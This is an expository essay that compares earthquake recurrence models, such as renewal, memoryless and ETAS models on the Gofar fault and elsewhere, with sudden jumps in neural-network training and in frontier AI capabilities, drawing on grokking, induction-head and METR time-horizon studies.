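In *Seismic Cycles and Earthquake Predictability on East Pacific Rise Transform Faults*, McGuire (2008) searched Gofar and three nearby faults for pairs of earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or above that broke overlapping areas. There were 16 such pairs, with a mean interval of 5.8 years and an aperiodicity of 0.2. The shortest interval was 4.6 years. Eight of the pairs were on Gofar, with a mean interval of 5.7 years and the same aperiodicity.

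A catalogue covering about 12 years cannot contain a 20-year interval, so its intervals will look fairly even whatever the process. To allow for this, McGuire assigned random dates within the same period to the earthquakes on Gofar and two neighbouring faults, then recalculated the intervals. The real intervals differed from the random ones with 99% confidence, mainly because none was short. Large earthquakes sometimes struck within a few days of each other, but always with centres more than 10 km apart. A patch that had just broken therefore seems to have been safer for several years, although the patches next to it were not.

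Because the westernmost patch had ruptured in 1992, 1997 and 2003, McGuire, Collins and colleagues placed seismometers on the sea floor there for 2008 (*Variations in earthquake rupture properties along the Gofar transform fault*, 2012). A magnitude 6.0 earthquake followed on September 18. *Setting the stage for the 2008 Mw 6 earthquake* (Grevemeyer, Ren and Lange, 2026) calls it the "predicted" event, although the deployment implied only a place and a rough date, with no stated probability. Using the figures from the 16 pairs, the Brownian model gives a 31% chance of an earthquake on that patch during 2008 and the memoryless model gives 16%, so the earthquake favours the accumulating-hazard model by only about two to one.

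*A model of the earthquake cycle along the Gofar oceanic transform faults* (Wei, He and Smith-Konter, 2024) gives dates for future ruptures. The model loads each fault patch at a steady rate and forecasts a rupture when stress reaches the average level at which that patch failed before, typically 2 to 3 megapascals (MPa). Most of the dates fall between 2026 and 2029, so this is a prospective test that has only just begun.

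Those dates may be less precise than the model suggests. It forecasts a rupture at the western end of the fault around the start of 2029, with an uncertainty of less than three months. Stress there has to climb from near zero to about 2.5 MPa in the 5.3 years after the ruptures of September 2023. Past failure stresses varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 MPa, which would take about a year to build up at that rate. The model also calculates stress largely from the time since the last rupture, so its nearly constant failure threshold mostly follows from the regular intervals between ruptures. One section in the middle of the fault was due to break by about 2022 but had not done so when the paper appeared.

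*Predictable seismic cycles result from structural rupture barriers on oceanic transform faults* (Gong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the patches' regularity to barriers between them, where the fault splits into several strands. Two of these barriers have stopped about 15 magnitude 6 earthquakes in three decades. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Researchers help solve mystery of clockwork-like earthquake system deep beneath the Pacific* (2026) describes the likely mechanism. Seawater fills the porous rock in the barrier. When a rupture arrives, the fluid pressure drops sharply and the rock briefly locks, so each patch breaks largely on its own.

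The Blanco fault, where the plates move at about half the speed, has repeat times of 13 to 14 years, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Seismic Cycles and Earthquake Predictability*. This fits accumulation, but slower loading would also lower the average rate in a memoryless model, so the lack of short intervals is better evidence of accumulation.

### Small repeating earthquakes

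Much smaller earthquakes also recur on the same patches. *Hierarchical repeating earthquakes with strong downward directivity* gives intervals of a few months to a few years for repeating earthquakes below magnitude 6 on plate boundaries. The usual explanation is that steady creep on the surrounding fault loads a locked patch. The 37 sequences that Ellsworth and colleagues pooled, many of them small repeaters, had an average aperiodicity of 0.44. They were less regular than the Alpine Fault or Gofar, and the evidence comes from completed sequences, not from forecasts.

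How researchers define a repeater also affects how regular it looks. In data from Gofar, Grevemeyer and colleagues separated similar earthquakes that recurred within a day, which they called bursts, from those that recurred after more than seven days. The split is useful for studying creep, but discarding the bursts before calculating aperiodicity would remove the clustering by definition.

### What surveys of many faults show

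A few regular faults could be exceptions, so surveys of many faults are more informative. Williams, Davis and Goodwin (2019), in *Do Large Earthquakes Occur at Regular Intervals Through Time?*, examined 31 prehistoric and historical records and judged 18 of them (58%) to be roughly regular, meaning that the probability that the record was random was less than 10%. If this threshold works like an ordinary false-alarm rate, about three of 31 memoryless faults would have passed by chance. The other 13 faults are not necessarily random, because a short record may be inconclusive.

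Griffin, Stirling and Wang (2020) analysed more than 100 earthquake records in *Periodicity and Clustering in the Long-term Earthquake Record*. Most were weakly regular: the intervals between earthquakes varied quite a bit, but less than a memoryless process would produce. The length of one interval did not help predict the next, consistent with a renewal model, which assumes that intervals are independent. Clustering appeared in slowly deforming regions, where large earthquakes occur less than once every 5,000 years on average.

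One of the longest earthquake records comes from Wrightwood, on the southern San Andreas fault. *Quasi-periodic recurrence of large earthquakes on the southern San Andreas fault* (2010) reports 29 ruptures there in about 3,000 years, spaced more regularly than a memoryless process would produce and not clustered. This result held under alternative interpretations of the geological layers.

All such records have flaws, but the flaws do not all bias estimates in the same direction. The table shows how several of them would affect estimates for a fault with a true mean interval of 330 years and a true aperiodicity of 0.33.

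| Record | Apparent aperiodicity |
|---|---|
| Complete and exactly dated | 0.33 |
| Each date has a random error of about 50 years | 0.39 |
| One earthquake in five is missing at random | 0.54 |
| Only three intervals, each divided by their own average | about 0.27 |

A record can also look too regular if it misses earthquakes that came soon after others. At a site that could not separate earthquakes less than 50 years apart, a memoryless fault with a recorded mean interval of 330 years would have an apparent aperiodicity of 0.85.

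The bias in the last row arises when analysts pool short records from different faults. They divide each interval by the average for its own fault to make the records comparable, but an unusually long interval raises that average, which shrinks the spread. Memoryless faults would show a pooled aperiodicity of 0.58 with two intervals each and 0.82 with five. Li and Guo (2026), in *Improved NB Model Analysis of Earthquake Recurrence Interval Coefficient of Variation*, found in simulations that a method Nishenko helped develop in 1987 underestimates aperiodicity by 30% to 40% when samples are small. Correcting for this raised their estimate for 26 fault segments in northern China from about 0.31 to 0.38. If the spread of 0.215 in the Pacific forecast had the same bias, the true value would be between 0.31 and 0.36.

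Different parts of a long earthquake record can suggest different recurrence patterns. *Validation of seismic hazard curves using a calibrated 14 ka lacustrine record* describes sediments from Wörthersee, a lake in Austria. In the older part of the record, the intervals between earthquakes have a mean of 608 years and an aperiodicity of 1.24, which suggests clustering. In the younger part, the mean is 114 years and the aperiodicity is 0.82, and statistical tests could not rule out a memoryless process. The lake's sensitivity to shaking probably changed about 2,800 years ago, so the difference may reflect changes in the lake more than the behavior of the faults.

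### Clustering and the epidemic-type model

Over days and weeks, earthquakes plainly cluster. A large one sets off aftershocks, at a rate that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it happened. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence model (ETAS) is a Hawkes process with this kind of decay:

$$\lambda(t)=r+\sum_{t_i<t}K\,10^{a(M_i-M_0)}\,(t-t_i+c)^{-p}.$$

Here $r$ is the background rate, and $t_i$ and $M_i$ are the time and magnitude of each past earthquake. $M_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the model, $K$ sets how strongly an earthquake of that size triggers others, and $a$ sets how fast triggering increases with magnitude. McGuire uses $a=0.8$ for the East Pacific faults, so an earthquake one magnitude unit larger triggers 6.3 times as many others.

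The last factor describes the decay. With McGuire's value of $p=1.2$, the triggered rate after ten days is about a sixteenth of the rate after one day. The small constant $c$ keeps the rate finite immediately after an earthquake. To forecast location, seismologists multiply each contribution by a factor that falls with distance.

In the standard version of ETAS, the size of a new earthquake does not depend on the size of the one that triggered it, so a small earthquake occasionally triggers a larger one and becomes a foreshock. During a long quiet spell the hazard falls to $r$ and stays there, so ETAS has memory but does not accumulate hazard.

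McGuire compared this model with the real faults by declaring an alarm around every recorded earthquake and counting how many of the 46 later main earthquakes, of magnitude 5 or above, fell inside one. Short alarms caught only about a tenth of the main earthquakes in 100 simulated ETAS catalogues, but a far larger share on the real faults. McGuire reproduced the real pattern by assuming that about 55% of earthquakes followed the previous one on the shorter of two very different timescales. Short alarms probably did better on the real faults because episodes of slow slip or fluid flow, which ETAS does not include, set off both the small earthquakes and the large ones.

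Whether the largest earthquakes cluster worldwide is less clear. Yuxuan Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Timing of large earthquakes follows a 'devil's staircase' pattern*, found clusters of large shallow earthquakes separated by long, irregular quiet intervals, both regionally and globally. Michael (2011), in *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes*, could not reject the hypothesis that large earthquakes occur at random apart from local aftershocks. Ben-Naim, Daub and Johnson (2013), in *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes*, removed aftershocks and found that the timing of the remaining earthquakes looked random for minimum magnitudes between 7.0 and 8.3. For minimum magnitudes of 8.4 and 8.5, the timing deviated from randomness, but not by enough to establish clustering.

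Those tests include few of the largest earthquakes. *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests* (2012) notes that the world has about two a decade above magnitude 8.3, or about 22 in 110 years. A test on so few events can easily miss moderate clustering, so a result consistent with randomness does not rule it out. The evidence for local triggering is much stronger and includes the pairs of large earthquakes that Kagan and Jackson collected.

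### Clusters over days, regularity over centuries

Large earthquakes on a fault can both recur regularly and cluster, because the two patterns operate on different timescales. One way to model this is to replace the constant $r$ in ETAS with the hazard from a renewal model. For example, a fault might have the Alpine Fault's mean recurrence interval and aperiodicity, with each great earthquake having a 5% chance of triggering another nearby within a year. The chance of a great earthquake in the next year would then be 5% just after the last one, about 0.001% a century later and 0.7% after 300 years.

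A single aperiodicity figure can hide a regular long cycle. If every great earthquake on a fault with an aperiodicity of 0.33 had one companion within a month, the aperiodicity of all the intervals together would be 1.10, which researchers would normally read as clustering. Counting each pair as one event would return the figure to 0.33. An analyst has to decide whether to forecast the companion, which matters to emergency services, or the long cycle, which matters more for building codes.

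Gofar and its neighbours show the same mixture in real data. Individual patches are regular, but their cycles are nearly in step, and 27 of the 31 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or above between 1990 and 2007 fall into four two-year bands. McGuire drew the bands after seeing the dates, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Still, a forecaster with only a regional list would see bursts and quiet spells, while someone watching one patch would see a five-year cycle. *Fault based recurrence models and occurrence probabilities of large earthquakes* reports that the 22 large earthquakes in the Corinth Rift since 1714 also cluster in time, even though its renewal models assume some regularity on each segment.

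### When accumulation gives useful forecasts

These cases suggest five conditions under which an accumulating-hazard model is worth using. The conditions are inferred from a few faults and are not an established result, but a claim that pressure is building toward an AI event would need to meet similar ones.

For large earthquakes to recur regularly, they should come from one isolated source. Berryman and colleagues attribute the Alpine Fault's regularity to its simple shape and its isolation from other faults, and barriers isolate the patches on the Gofar fault. California's faults do not meet this condition. Field says in *Reassessing California's overdue earthquake tab* (Morton, 2019) that a large earthquake on the San Andreas could shut down a parallel fault in a way that the official model does not include. Field also says in *Insights on the Coefficient of Variability of Ground-Rupturing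 Earthquakes* (2015) that unless a fault has clear segments, there is no good reason to expect a renewal pattern at any one point on it.

For large earthquakes to recur regularly, loading should be steady and fast enough to outweigh disturbances. In the Brownian model, aperiodicity is inversely proportional to the square root of the loading rate. If nothing else changed, a fault loaded at 1/25 of Gofar's rate would have an aperiodicity of 1 instead of 0.2. This may help explain the clustering that Griffin and colleagues found in slowly deforming regions.

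The threshold also has to be stable. At Gofar, it is stable in some patches but not in others. By Wei and colleagues' calculations, one patch near the eastern end failed at between 3.3 and 3.9 MPa in each of four cycles, while part of the middle section failed at values from 1.3 to 4.2 MPa. A forecast based on the average threshold is useful for the eastern patch but nearly useless for the patch in the middle section.

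For large earthquakes to recur regularly, each one should release most of the load. On the fast oceanic faults, Boettcher and McGuire (2009) infer that the repeating patches slip only in earthquakes, which recur after about 70 cm of plate motion. The nearby Quebrada fault has the same loading rate but had only one earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or above in 17 years, apparently because it releases most of its load by creeping. Kamchatka also fails the condition, because the 1952 earthquake probably left much of the strain in place. ENN's *Faults' Hot Streaks and Slumps Could Change Earthquake Hazard Assessments* (2019) describes a model by Seth Stein and colleagues for faults of this kind, in which the chance of another earthquake depends on whether a cluster is still under way. The condition may not be strict, since successive earthquakes on the same East Pacific patch differed in size by a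 factor of up to five but still recurred regularly.

Finally, the record has to be long enough to show that the other conditions hold. The Alpine Fault has 24 dated ruptures. No segment in the Corinth Rift has more than four since 1714, so researchers calculated aperiodicities of 0.6 to 0.9 from uncertainties in slip rates and magnitudes instead of from observed intervals. Those figures measure uncertainty about the average interval, so they are not evidence that the earthquakes recur regularly.

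## Sudden learning during a single training run

If a hidden build-up precedes some sudden changes in AI, it should be easiest to find in a training run. Researchers can repeat a neural network's training thousands of times and inspect every number in the network at any step, whereas seismologists cannot replay a fault's history or directly measure the stress at depth.

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers that usually start out random. At each training step, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent measures the network's error on a small batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. Sometimes the error stays flat for most of the run and then drops suddenly. During the flat part, the algorithm may be searching at random, so that success is equally likely at each step and the hazard is memoryless. Or the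 weights may be moving steadily towards a solution without affecting the error yet, so that the hazard is rising.

### The sparse parity task

Barak, Edelman and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained networks to take a string of random bits, for example 50, and output the parity of a few of them, meaning whether the number of ones among bits such as 4, 17 and 32 was even or odd. The inputs did not mark which bits mattered, and with 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

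On this task, a network that has two of the three bits right does no better than chance. Suppose it correctly uses bits 4 and 17 but has bit 5 in place of bit 32. Bit 32 is random and flips the right answer half the time, so the network is right on exactly half of the examples, as it would be with three wrong bits. The error therefore doesn't fall until the network has all three bits.

Even so, ordinary networks learned the task. Barak and colleagues tried 15 main designs on strings of 10 to 30 bits in which two to four bits were relevant. At the best learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), every design solved every version in at least 5 of 25 runs. Most error curves had a long plateau near 50%, then fell rapidly. They also proved that, for one simplified network with long inputs, nearly all of the training time passes before the error drops below 49%. Two wide designs improved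 steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

### A million runs against random search

If each step tested one set of bits at random, the chance of success would be the same every time. With $n$ bits and $k$ relevant ones,

$$P(\text{success at step } t)=(1-p)^{t-1}p,\qquad p=1\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a training run has the same chance of succeeding at every step, the number of steps it takes follows a geometric distribution, the step-by-step version of the exponential. The most likely single step for success is the first, and about 6.7% of runs would succeed within the first tenth of the median time.

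Barak and colleagues plotted histograms of success times over a million runs and saw no successes near the start. This also rules out a search that never repeats a guess. Such a search has a rising hazard, because each failure leaves fewer sets to try, but 5% of its runs would still succeed within the first tenth of the median time.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, networks trained from the same starting weights on different random examples succeeded at similar times, whereas success times varied a great deal between different starting weights. The starting weights therefore determined much of the timing, which would not happen if each batch of examples had the same independent chance of producing success. The paper also reports that widening the networks stopped improving success times once they were fairly wide, whereas a thousand independent random searches would find the answer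 about a thousand times sooner than one.

The histograms had long upper tails, so a few runs took far longer than most. Since starting weights matter so much, a run still flat well past the usual time probably started with bad weights. The hazard across a group of runs could then rise at first and fall later, as the faster runs finish and only the slow ones remain.

### What moves during the plateau

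While the error is flat, the weights still move in a useful direction on average. In the simplest case that Barak and colleagues analyse, a single artificial neuron starts with every weight equal to 1. The average adjustment is larger for the weights on relevant bits than for the others, and nine times as large when four of 31 bits are relevant. But it is tiny compared with the noise from individual examples. If the weights stayed near their starting values, the average adjustments to a relevant weight would take about 80,000 examples to add up to the typical size of the accumulated noise.

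This resembles the Brownian model of a fault, with its steady load and random walk, except that here researchers can measure the load. Their progress measure is the largest distance that any weight $w_i$ has moved from its starting value:

$$\rho_t=\max_i\,|w_{i,t}-w_{i,0}|.$$

It rises during the plateau, more distinctly than when the same kind of network trains on pure noise. The error falls only after the relevant weights have grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

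The evidence against a memoryless search is very strong for this task, but there is weaker evidence that $\rho_t$ would make a good forecast, because Barak and colleagues plotted it alongside the error and did not use it to predict when particular runs would succeed.

### Grokking

Networks can also stall after they appear to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on half of the entries in a table for division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The networks had nearly memorised those entries within 1,000 steps. They showed very little ability to fill in the missing entries until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to do so almost perfectly. This delayed generalisation became known as grokking.

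The delay depends heavily on the conditions. For one operation, with 25% to 30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% of the data added 40% to 50% to the median time. At that rate, removing 5% would make the median time five to eight times as long. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, the amount of data and the penalty on large weights jointly determine whether and when grokking occurs. A forecaster who applies a typical delay from one set-up to another could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

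Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network had learned addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network represented numbers as rotations around a circle, using five key frequencies, and added the angles. The researchers calculated two progress measures at earlier points in training: the error when they removed everything except the key frequencies, and the error when they removed only the key frequencies. Both measures changed smoothly before test accuracy jumped, which happened after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers because training penalised large weights. Test accuracy jumped in that last phase, after the network had built the general method.

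Nanda and colleagues mention a rival explanation, in which the network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Their progress measures change smoothly, which is evidence against this explanation for modular addition. But they could calculate these measures only after finding the five frequencies in the finished network, so someone watching the run would not have had them. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) adds that earlier work had not adequately explained why a good progress measure tracks grokking.

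Some plateaus never end, so a long wait can be evidence that a run will never succeed. On one of the operations that Power and colleagues tried, no network generalised within the allotted time, even when trained on 95% of the table. Suppose half of all runs eventually learn a skill, and successful runs take 10,000 steps on average. If the hazard for successful runs is memoryless, a run that is still flat after 20,000 steps has a 12% chance of ever succeeding. If their learning times instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, the chance is less than one in a million. An overdue run is therefore more likely to have failed when successful runs have more regular timing.

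### Chance differences between runs

Two runs with the same design and data can differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to handle the longer numbers and a group that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size.

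Researchers found a similar split in a language model, the version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, and each time continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the questions made up 5% of the training text, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. Random guessing gives 25%, so the split mostly reflects whether a model had learned the format. The models also formed separate groups on a continuous measure of error, so the split was not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

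The model size at which a skill first appears therefore depends partly on luck. Suppose the skill has a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of appearing at five successive sizes, and a developer trains one model at each. The first success has a 27% chance of coming at the second size, 32% at the third and 22% at the fourth. If it comes at the fourth, the three earlier failures did not make it more likely, because each run starts afresh with a chance that depends on the model's size, as in a changing-rate process.

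The point in a run at which a model learns a skill also varies. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies of the model. An attention pattern determines which earlier words a component of the model draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later copy's attention patterns for 16 components on the earlier copy, they recovered most of the improvement, so learning those patterns was evidently the bottleneck.

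"Randomly" in that title means that the timing differs between seeds, not that the hazard is constant. Ten runs per size would be a weak test of a constant hazard. The parity times also varied between seeds, yet they were clearly not memoryless. Differences between seeds may also look larger on a single prompt than on a broad test. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten runs at each of five sizes, found that language-model training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

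### Forecasts for language models

When a large language model seems to plateau, the first thing to check is whether only its score has stalled. If an answer has ten parts and all must be right, a model that gets each part right 50% of the time scores 0.1%, rising to 11% at 80% per part and 60% at 95%. Tracking the parts would have revealed the progress. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that all-or-nothing scoring explains some apparent jumps but not all, since others also appear in continuous measures.

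Delayed learning does occur in language models, although *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that the original definition of grokking does not fit them, because they see most of their training text about once and that text mixes many kinds of material. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by dividing grammar examples according to what the model had already seen. In models of 35 million to 130 million parameters, accuracy rose on the examples that stood in for training data before it rose on the rest. Barez and colleagues caution that no one has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale training.

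Researchers have had most success with induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings chosen before training largely determine when these heads form. With $B$ passages per step and $C$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in each, the number of steps is about

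$$\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With a batch of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the transition comes at about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages, it comes at about 780 steps but 407 million tokens, so the larger batch brings the transition forward in steps but delays it in tokens. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and results varied little across three seeds.

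That formula gives the same date for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to improve on it by watching for a component that attends to the previous token, which forms earlier and which induction heads rely on. In 30 runs of a two-layer network, the induction skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the process were memoryless with a mean of about 6,500 steps, the chance that all 30 runs would take at least 5,650 steps would be less than one in a hundred billion. The warning came a median of 975 steps before the skill, and prediction intervals 300 steps wide contained the step at which the skill appeared in all 15 held-out runs. A rule based on the training error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

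Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs:

| What changed | Runs in which the skill arrived inside the forecast interval |
|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate, using a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The revision was necessary because halving the learning rate had more than doubled the gap between warning and skill. Under the new rule, the skill appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.36. A warning at step 5,500 therefore gives an interval of about 6,100 to 7,500 steps, which is not much narrower than the full range of the original 30 runs. However, the new rule can work for settings nobody has tried.

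False alarms were the more serious weakness. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason unrelated to induction, and the warning went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Those false alarms disappeared when the warning also required an early improvement in behaviour at the same time. These tests are better evidence than most of the literature because they were prospective and included known failures, but they cover only one skill in very small networks.

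### When a rising hazard is useful

To predict when a jump will happen, a forecaster needs to know how far the hidden quantity still has to go, as well as that hidden progress exists. The forecaster can learn that distance from earlier runs under similar conditions or from an understanding of the mechanism. Howe had both, but a developer training its largest model usually has only one run, and for most skills of concern nobody knows which internal change precedes the jump.

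Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and then look for traces of it in saved copies. They consider forecasting underdeveloped for the transitions that matter most for safety. As an alternative, they describe fine-tuning small models on a task, measuring how much earlier the skill then appears, and extrapolating. Charlie Snell and colleagues used this method in 2024 to predict whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method can be used to predict which model will have the skill, but not when during training the skill will appear.

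These experiments support a hazard that rises before a jump, but they don't test whether it then drops and builds again, as a renewal model also requires. A network normally learns a given skill only once in a training run. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, a network learned the parts of a rule in separate jumps, but each part was a different thing to learn. Testing whether one jump makes the next less likely for a while requires a longer series, such as successive record-setting AI systems.

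## Jumps in the capability of the best AI systems

The records set by successive AI systems form a longer series than a single training run can provide. To use it, a forecaster has to decide how large an advance counts as a jump, then check whether progress really jumped or only appeared to.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by asking how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a metric was rising by $r$ a year, stood at $y_0$ at time $t_0$ and reaches $y_1$ at time $t_1$, the size of the jump in years is

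$$J=\frac{y_1-y_0}{r}-(t_1-t_0).$$

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives the example of a metric that stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the development arrived 95 years early. For a metric that grows by a steady percentage, $y$ is the logarithm of the measurement.

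The result depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. If they had been growing hyperbolically, as data on British warships suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

A threshold in years also has to suit the speed of the field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR originally found that the time horizon had been doubling every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 17 doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take about 70 working years.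 A one-year jump would multiply the time horizon by 3.3. The ten-year minimum that works for bridges and ships would therefore miss almost any jump that could happen in AI, and a minimum of one or two years is more sensible.

With a threshold that low, measurement error matters. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. But a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about eight months of progress. The scale can also create apparent jumps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than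 raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steadily improving systems would appear to jump as their horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends (38 in the final tables). Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Five more clearly put a metric between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much. Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. Chess ratings were so smooth that even the most striking point,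 in 2008, was only four years ahead of the trend.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of more than a century. AI Impacts calls such figures a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends, because its researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped. If only 5% of all trends contained such a jump, but the researchers were ten times as likely to notice those trends as others, 34% of the trends they examined would contain one. Nishenko's choice of earthquake zones had a similar bias.

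The base rate depends even more on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 clear century-sized jumps per year, which suggests a 0.1% annual chance. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. If AI developers set ten records a year and each had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the annual chance would be 13%. That is surely too high, because AI records come much closer together than most of those in the study, so each is less likely to be a century ahead.

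The table compares the number of jumps per trend with what a Poisson distribution with the same average would give.

| Jumps in a trend | Trends with this many clear century-sized jumps | Poisson | Trends with this many jumps of ten years or more, clear or not | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26.3 | 18 | 3.8 |
| One | 10 | 9.7 | 6 | 8.7 |
| Two or more | 2 | 2.0 | 14 | 25.6 |

The clear century-sized jumps fit the memoryless pattern almost exactly. The close fit is partly luck, because the trends cover different lengths of time and some share events. The larger set is heavily overdispersed, with 88 jumps concentrated in 20 trends. One jump may make another more likely, or some metrics may be more prone to jumps, like the failure-prone planes in Proschan's data. There is good evidence that metrics differ, since features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps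 per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics.

### Steps, slopes and batches

A sudden gain can take three shapes. In a step, the metric jumps and then continues rising at its old rate. In a change of slope, it starts rising faster and stays at the faster rate. In a batch, several advances that would normally have come out one at a time are delayed and appear together, which returns the metric to the line it was on before the delay. The figures below are for an imaginary metric that normally gains 10 points a year.

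| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Step | 110 | 120 | 130 | 155 | 165 | 175 |
| Change of slope | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |
| Batch | 110 | 110 | 110 | 140 | 150 | 160 |

The batch's 30-point gain in year 4 looks like the biggest breakthrough, but it only brings the metric back to where steady progress would have put it. The step and the change of slope are hard to tell apart that year but differ by 15 points two years later. A forecaster in year 4 needs to check the earlier years for signs of a stall, which would suggest a batch, and then wait for more data to tell a step from a change of slope.

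Grace counted 15 trends with sharp changes in their rate of progress among AI Impacts' 38, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when it jumped with a new family of materials, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, whereas an accumulating-hazard model would predict a quiet period.

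### What happened at the frontier

The most careful test of whether AI progress has sped up is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four metrics: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

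Two separate straight lines best described the first three metrics, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump in 2024 and was two to three times as steep as the other. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and WeirdML showed no acceleration. The metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models on these tasks.

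In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that the index's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models did not accelerate then, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, an increase of about the same size as OpenAI's. The industry's best score sped up only once because one company took over the lead from the other.

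A sharper change appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

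Nine months of progress at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. If OpenAI had released a single model at the end of that period, the model would have been 4.6 years ahead of expectations. If it had released a model every three months, each would have been a jump of only 1.5 years. A change of slope can therefore look like one large jump or several small ones, depending on the release schedule.

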